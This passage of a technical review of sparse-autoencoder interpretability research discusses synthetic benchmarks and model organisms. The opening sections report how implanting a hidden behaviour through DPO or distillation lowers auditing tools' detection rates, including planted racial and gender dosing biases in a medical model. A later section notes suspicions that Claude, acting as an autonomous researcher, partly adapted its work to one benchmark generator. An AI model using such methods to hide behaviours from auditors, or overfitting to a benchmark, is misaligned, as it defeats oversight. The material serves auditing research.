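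Two other changes worked better. The first inserted the behaviour into the data for a normal stage of the model's training instead of adding a separate stage afterwards. The researchers did this with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The second was distillation, in which a clean model of a different type learns from a model organism's answers. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones. When the teacher had learned the behaviour through a separate DPO stage, the figure was 6.0%. SAEs gave so little usable signal in these tests that the researchers left them out of the main results.

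Fine-tuning can damage a model, so a model that is harder to read is not necessarily more realistic. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) checked whether organisms had kept their general knowledge, conversational ability and natural style of reasoning. In 19 of the organisms from the previous study, the logit lens, which translates activations directly into tokens, revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more general knowledge (ρ = 0.76). Damage from training may therefore hide a behaviour that would be readable in an undamaged model.

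They also planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Minder and colleagues' test for traces of narrow fine-tuning found almost none here, even without mixed-in data, so narrow fine-tuning doesn't always leave traces. Mixing in chat data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the chat data, such as frequent bullet points.

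Wang and colleagues recommend moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_fine-tuned.

In the example shown, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as in the fully fine-tuned model, and it fell below the threshold only at q = 0.6 or lower. Medical accuracy and natural reasoning recovered as q decreased. Better-preserved models were not always easier to audit. Racial bias was more visible in models with higher medical accuracy, but gender bias was less visible in models with better conversational ability. These are correlations, so they don't show that preserving a model's abilities changes how visible its bias is.

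## How far does planted structure resemble that of real language models?

Results from planted data carry over to a language model only if the two are alike in the ways that affect the method. SynthSAEBench, the generator with 16,384 known features, assumes that every feature is a single random direction, that few features are active at once, and that activations are exact sums of features. Researchers have compared these assumptions with real models, but often using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which make their own errors.

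### The number of features

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and counting an SAE's latents doesn't give the number. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million were in use. Several latents can also represent the same feature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that doubled the width of an SAE and found that only a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts.

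Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compared their benchmark with real models by the amount of superposition instead. For N random directions in D dimensions, their measure of superposition, the average largest overlap, is approximately

√(2 ln N / D).

This gives 0.16 for the benchmark, close to the exact value of about 0.15. (The formula in *SynthSAEBench* lacks the 2 and would give 0.11.) The number of features has little effect because the formula uses only its logarithm. *How much superposition is there*, a forum post about the calculation, likens the benchmark to a billion features in 2,048 dimensions, for which the formula gives 0.14. Ten trillion features, roughly one per token of a typical model's training text, would overlap by only 0.09 in 8,192 dimensions.

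These estimates assume that real directions are random, and they ignore how many features are active at once. By a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, m features with k active at once need about k ln(m/k) dimensions. The benchmark therefore needs 27% of its dimensions. A billion features in a 2,048-dimensional space would need 29% of the dimensions if 34 features were active at once, and all of them if about 130 were active. Both the total number of features and the number active at once are unknown in real models. An SAE's L0 doesn't settle the second number, because researchers choose L0 or the penalty that determines it.

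### Random directions and structured geometry

In the benchmark, related features have unrelated directions, but language models seem to arrange them more systematically. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Park and colleagues found that a category and its subcategories tend to lie at right angles, while subcategories of the same category form the corners of a shape. Random directions in 768 dimensions come close to the first pattern but don't reproduce the second. For example, four subcategories at the corners of a tetrahedron have a cosine similarity of −1/3 with one another, while random directions have one close to 0.

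SAEs are a risky tool for measuring this geometry because they can create it. In the earlier example of hedging, a latent for "dog" took on the average of four breeds whose directions were all at right angles. A latent for one breed then only needs to add the difference between that breed and the average. Any two of these differences have a cosine similarity of −1/3, so unrelated breeds would appear to form a tetrahedron. This may explain why Costa and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs gave sibling latents negative overlaps that the planted directions did not have.

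### Curved features

Some features may not be single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2025) argues this, and the best-known example is the circle of weekdays. But the months in the Wikipedia toy network showed that a circle alone doesn't settle the question. Shi and colleagues describe another possible case, in which a language model represents a count of characters along a curve.

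An SAE treats a curved feature differently from a planted direction. Suppose a feature can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE represents it with one latent at a time. With 8 evenly spaced latents, the reconstruction leaves out 5.0% of the squared length on average, and with 16 it leaves out 1.3%. If the circle is active on 10% of inputs, each of the 8 extra latents lowers the average error by 0.00046. A latent for a separate feature of strength 1 would lower the error by less than this if that feature were active on fewer than one input in 2,200, so the SAE would do better to divide the circle more finely than to learn the rare feature.

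Michaud and colleagues (2025) analysed this competition in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds* (a manifold is a curve or surface on which a feature's values lie). They concluded that, under some conditions, SAEs would learn far fewer features than they have latents. SynthSAEBench can't show this effect because it has no curved features.

Fel and colleagues (2025) propose a different structure, based on the vision model DINO. They suggest that because attention computes weighted averages, activations fill polytopes (shapes with corners and flat sides). A feature can then become stronger only if others become weaker. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to imitate this by replacing the strict exclusion between sibling features with gradual exclusion.

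### Features that are active most of the time

In the benchmark, no feature fires on more than 40% of samples or has a negative strength. But SAEs trained on language models usually contain some dense latents, which are active on a large share of all tokens. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that dense latents often come in pairs with opposite directions. When they removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned few dense latents, which suggests that the model causes them, not SAE training.

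Such a pair might represent a single quantity that can be positive or negative, such as position relative to a midpoint. An SAE needs two latents for this quantity because latent values can't be negative. The generator has no such quantities, so its data can't show whether they make the sparse features harder to find.

### Error that SAEs do not explain

Apart from a constant, every planted activation is an exact sum of features. Real activations leave SAEs with an error that researchers call dark matter. Shi and colleagues review measurements by Engels and colleagues, who fitted the unexplained share of variance at one layer of Gemma 2 9B as

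0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317),

where n is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. Even an infinitely wide SAE would leave 18.6%, although this last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the widths they tested.

A dense component without sparse structure could produce such a floor. Gao and colleagues found that doubling the number of latents reduced the error on GPT-2 small activations, excluding a constant term, by about 16%, but reduced the error on random Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions by only about 3%. If part of a real activation resembles Gaussian data, larger SAEs will hardly reduce the error from that part.

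Engels and colleagues also found that a linear function of the activation could partly predict the SAE's error, with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72. The same would happen with planted data, so this need not be a sign of hidden structure. Suppose the features an SAE misses make up a share q of the variance, are uncorrelated with the others, and spread evenly over all dimensions. The best linear prediction of the error is then q times the activation's deviation from its mean, and its R² is q. The oracle with 4,096 true directions misses about a quarter of the benchmark's variance, so the R² for its error should be about 0.25.

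In a real model, later layers also use the activations, and the directions that matter most to those layers are not necessarily the ones with the most variance. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a direction that hardly affected the model's output, while an SAE trained partly to preserve the output used two. Planted activations have no later layers to make one feature more important than another.

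### Outlier dimensions

In some networks, a few coordinates of the activation have large values that barely change from one input to the next. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure this by

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖,

where μ is the average activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. Before training, a latent with encoder direction w receives

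w·h = w·μ + w·(h − μ).

The first term is the same for every input. If γ is large, this constant outweighs the second term, so some latents fire on every input and others never fire. Simon and colleagues derived a formula for the share of latents that a ReLU sets to zero on all of 100,000 inputs: Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This share is almost zero for γ = 1, but 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15. In TopK SAEs, the latents that always fire also take up some of the k active places, leaving fewer for the rest. With 64 of 8,192 latents active, a similar formula predicts that 98% of latents never fire for γ = 15, the approximate value for the protein model AlphaFold3.

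The firing rates and strengths in SynthSAEBench imply a γ of about 0.2, because the average activation has a length of about 5 and a typical activation has a length of 28. This is probably not a serious mismatch with language models. GPT-2 also has a γ below 1, and Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. But on many protein and vision models, most latents stayed dead even with the best settings. Subtracting the average activation before training reduced the initial share of dead latents on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%, so a researcher can remove most of the difference between these models and the planted data.

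### SAEs on untrained transformers

A close statistical match between planted and real activations would not show that the generator imitates what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues found that SAEs often score about as well on untrained transformers as on trained ones, perhaps partly because text itself has sparse structure. A generator could therefore reproduce the statistics of language-model activations by imitating text passed through random weights.

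The difference between trained and untrained models is much clearer when researchers know what the model should represent. Shi and colleagues report the scores from the chess experiments by Karvonen and colleagues for single facts about the board (coverage) and for the whole position (board reconstruction).

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
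| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Some of the facts were still easy to guess without knowing the board state. At an early layer, board reconstruction was 0.52 when it included pieces on their starting squares and 0.01 when it didn't. Probes on a random model reached 0.89 for castling rights, which depend partly on how many moves the players have made.

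### Is the benchmark a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge most of these differences, but their argument for the benchmark doesn't require it to be realistic. They call the benchmark a "lower-bound test". SAEs assume that features are linear directions, and the benchmark is built so that this is true. They argue that an SAE design that fails even there is unlikely to work on a real model.

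The argument works only if the benchmark is easier than a real model in every respect that affects the result. It is easier in several respects, since it has no curved features, dense components or unexplained error. But in other respects it may be harder:

- **Crowding.** By its designers' own estimate, its directions overlap more than those of ten trillion features would in a large language model.
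- **Placement.** A trained network can arrange its features to limit harmful interference, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did. The generator places features without regard to which ones occur together.
- **Hierarchy.** About two thirds of the features belong to strict trees, which encourage absorption, and nobody knows how common such trees are in real models.
- **Strength.** All features have similar average strengths, and most vary little. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths more variable, every design recovered the directions better, though the latents became less accurate as detectors.

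The inference can go wrong. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues with equal firing rates, Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of the planted features. Those features were linear and independent, so by the same reasoning, one would have rejected the design. Yet on Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs have much less absorption than the alternatives. The planted features may have been unusually crowded, which would mean that a test can be too hard even when every feature is a direction.

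SynthSAEBench shows that SAEs make errors even when all features are linear, so nonlinear features aren't needed to explain why SAEs fail on language models. But nonlinear features could still contribute to those failures, along with flaws in the SAEs and their training. The benchmark therefore doesn't support Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's conclusion that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the linear representation hypothesis.

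### Five findings that were already known

As evidence that results carry over, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five findings about language models that also appear on their benchmark:

1. Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts well despite poor reconstruction.
2. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but detect concepts poorly.
3. SAE latents are worse detectors than probes trained with labels.
4. A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision.
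5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well.

The benchmark's paper cites earlier work for all five findings, so they were known before the benchmark came out. The agreement shows the generator is consistent with what researchers had already seen. The evidence would be stronger if the benchmark had predicted a result that someone later confirmed on a language model.

Some of the findings would probably appear on almost any data. Labels nearly always help a classifier, and a detector that fires more often usually catches more cases and raises more false alarms. The fifth finding depends partly on tuning, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's starting threshold and other settings to suit the synthetic data.

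The success of Matryoshka SAEs is more informative, since the data of Korznikov and colleagues did not produce it. *SAEBench* (2025) found a similar result when it compared more than 200 SAEs on language models: Matryoshka SAEs did well at detecting and separating concepts. But Chanin later advised against two of the SAEBench tests that favour Matryoshka, partly because they disagreed with the ground truth in SynthSAEBench, so it would be circular to use them as support for SynthSAEBench. The low absorption of Matryoshka SAEs on language models is better support, because it comes from a different test.

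If Matching Pursuit exploits chance overlaps between directions, as the benchmark paper concludes, its lead in reconstruction should be larger in language models with narrower layers, other things being equal.

### Designs that moved from planted data to language models

The most direct evidence comes from SAE designs that researchers tried in both settings.

| Design | On planted data | On a language model |
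|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | recovered a tree of 20 features without absorption | absorption of 0.05 instead of 0.49, and 70% of variance explained instead of 72% |
| Matching Pursuit | the only one of four designs to recover both levels of a 20-feature tree | better reconstruction, but worse concept detection and more absorption |
| SAE tuned on SynthSAEBench | F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84 | one major change seems to fail, and the others are unproven |

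**Matryoshka.** The toy data of Bussmann and colleagues had 20 features in 20 dimensions, of which only 1.2 features were active on average. A standard SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the tree. They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The numbers in the table compare Matryoshka with BatchTopK at an L0 of 40. BatchTopK also needed an average of three latents to represent a word's first letter, compared with one for Matryoshka.

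This is a clear success for toy data, because the same defect appeared in both settings and the same remedy reduced it. But the evidence for the language model is limited to first letters, and Matryoshka did no better than other designs on board-game models with known positions. Bussmann and colleagues also used different designs in the two settings, with ReLUs and nested dictionaries of random sizes for the toy data, and BatchTopK and fixed sizes for Gemma.

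**Matching Pursuit.** Costa and colleagues adapted the same kind of toy tree, with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. When siblings overlapped only slightly, standard and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption, Matryoshka distorted the relations between siblings, and only Matching Pursuit recovered the whole structure. Matching Pursuit also gave the best reconstructions of activations from four vision models. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes another design for hierarchies and notes that neither Matryoshka nor Matching Pursuit identifies which latent is the parent of which.

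The advantage did not carry over to Gemma 2 2B. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, Chanin trained SAEs with about 32,000 latents at L0 values of about 85 and 265. Matching Pursuit explained the most variance at both L0 values but was worse than BatchTopK and Matryoshka at detecting concepts, whether the classifier could use one latent or 16. It also had more absorption than either. Training a Matching Pursuit SAE took around 24 hours, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE. Chanin calls the comparison informal, and it covers only one layer of one model.

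The way Matching Pursuit chooses latents may explain the absorption. Suppose an activation consists of "animal" and "dog" directions at right angles, each with strength 1. If the dictionary has a column for the combination, (animal + dog)/√2, its dot product with the activation is 1.41, compared with 1 for "animal". Matching Pursuit therefore chooses the combination first, which reconstructs the whole activation, and the "animal" latent stays off. An ordinary SAE has to learn encoder weights that switch "animal" off when a dog is present, whereas Matching Pursuit does this automatically once the combined column exists.

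Results on small toy data were therefore misleading about Matching Pursuit, while results on SynthSAEBench matched those from the language model. But Chanin had published the language-model results before the benchmark appeared, so this match was not a prediction either.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes a more demanding test, in which Chanin asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to improve SAE scores on SynthSAEBench and let it propose, run and report its own experiments. Within about two days, Claude raised the F1 score to the level of probes trained with labels.

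One of the changes was an encoder based on LISTA, a 2010 algorithm. After the usual encoding, it calculates what the reconstruction missed and uses this to correct the latent values, and a setting η controls the size of each correction. More than three rounds of correction raised explained variance but made the latents match the planted features less well. On language models, an η of 0.3 seemed to break the SAE, and smaller values had effects that couldn't be distinguished from noise. Other changes, such as sorting the latents by how often they fire, may well help, but Chanin estimated that testing a single change properly could cost more than $1,000 in computing.

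Chanin suspects that Claude partly adapted the SAE to this particular generator. Another researcher's Claude agents reached an F1 of 0.989 on the same benchmark by instead removing active latents that contributed too little to the reconstruction. This is higher than the supervised probes' 0.974, but nobody in the discussion had tested this method on a language model. A design's score on the generator it was optimised for is weak evidence of how well it will work on other data. Chanin therefore planned to build a set of generators with different properties.

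The study of outlier dimensions is a better example of moving from planted to real data. Simon and colleagues derived a formula for the share of dead latents and confirmed it on synthetic activations in which they set γ. They then applied it, without fitting anything, to 454 combinations of models and layers. The rank correlation between γ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents silenced by the ReLU and 0.89 for those excluded by TopK. This test was possible because researchers can count dead latents in any SAE, unlike correctly recovered features in a language model.

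### Planted data built from real activations

A generator could also start from a real model, but SynthSAEBench copies little more than the number of dimensions and the lengths of the activations in one layer of Pythia-160m.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations Composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from the latents of a trained SAE and tested how GPT-2's later layers responded to small changes in them. Simple random mixtures of latents did not behave like real activations. Mixtures that also imitated the sparsity of real activations and the similarities between their latents came much closer. Real activations still had more pronounced plateaus around them, which are regions where small changes have little effect on the output.

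Artificial activations of this kind could serve as a benchmark with known features, but those features would be one SAE's latents, including any absorbed or mixed ones. A new SAE that made the same mistakes would score high.

Makelov and colleagues (2025) used known features that were already in the model. They studied how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence, a task for which earlier circuit research had identified the relevant attributes. As Shi and colleagues describe it, they defined the direction for each value of an attribute as

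E[h | value] − E[h],

the average activation for inputs with that value minus the overall average. These directions passed three tests: rebuilding the activations from them preserved the model's behaviour, removing them destroyed it, and editing them changed the answer as expected. SAEs trained on text from this task came close to the same results. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, although they had also received less tuning. The method provides known features in real activations, but only for attributes that researchers have already worked out.

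A researcher could also insert a new feature by adding a random direction w to real activations on chosen inputs,

h′ = h + f·w,

and checking whether an SAE trained on h′ finds w. The surrounding activations would then contain whatever curves, dense components and outliers the model has. But a random w would lack the relations to other features that training gives a learned one, and the later layers would have no use for it. Fine-tuning makes the network learn the new behaviour itself, but then the designer no longer knows the direction, and the training can leave artificial traces.
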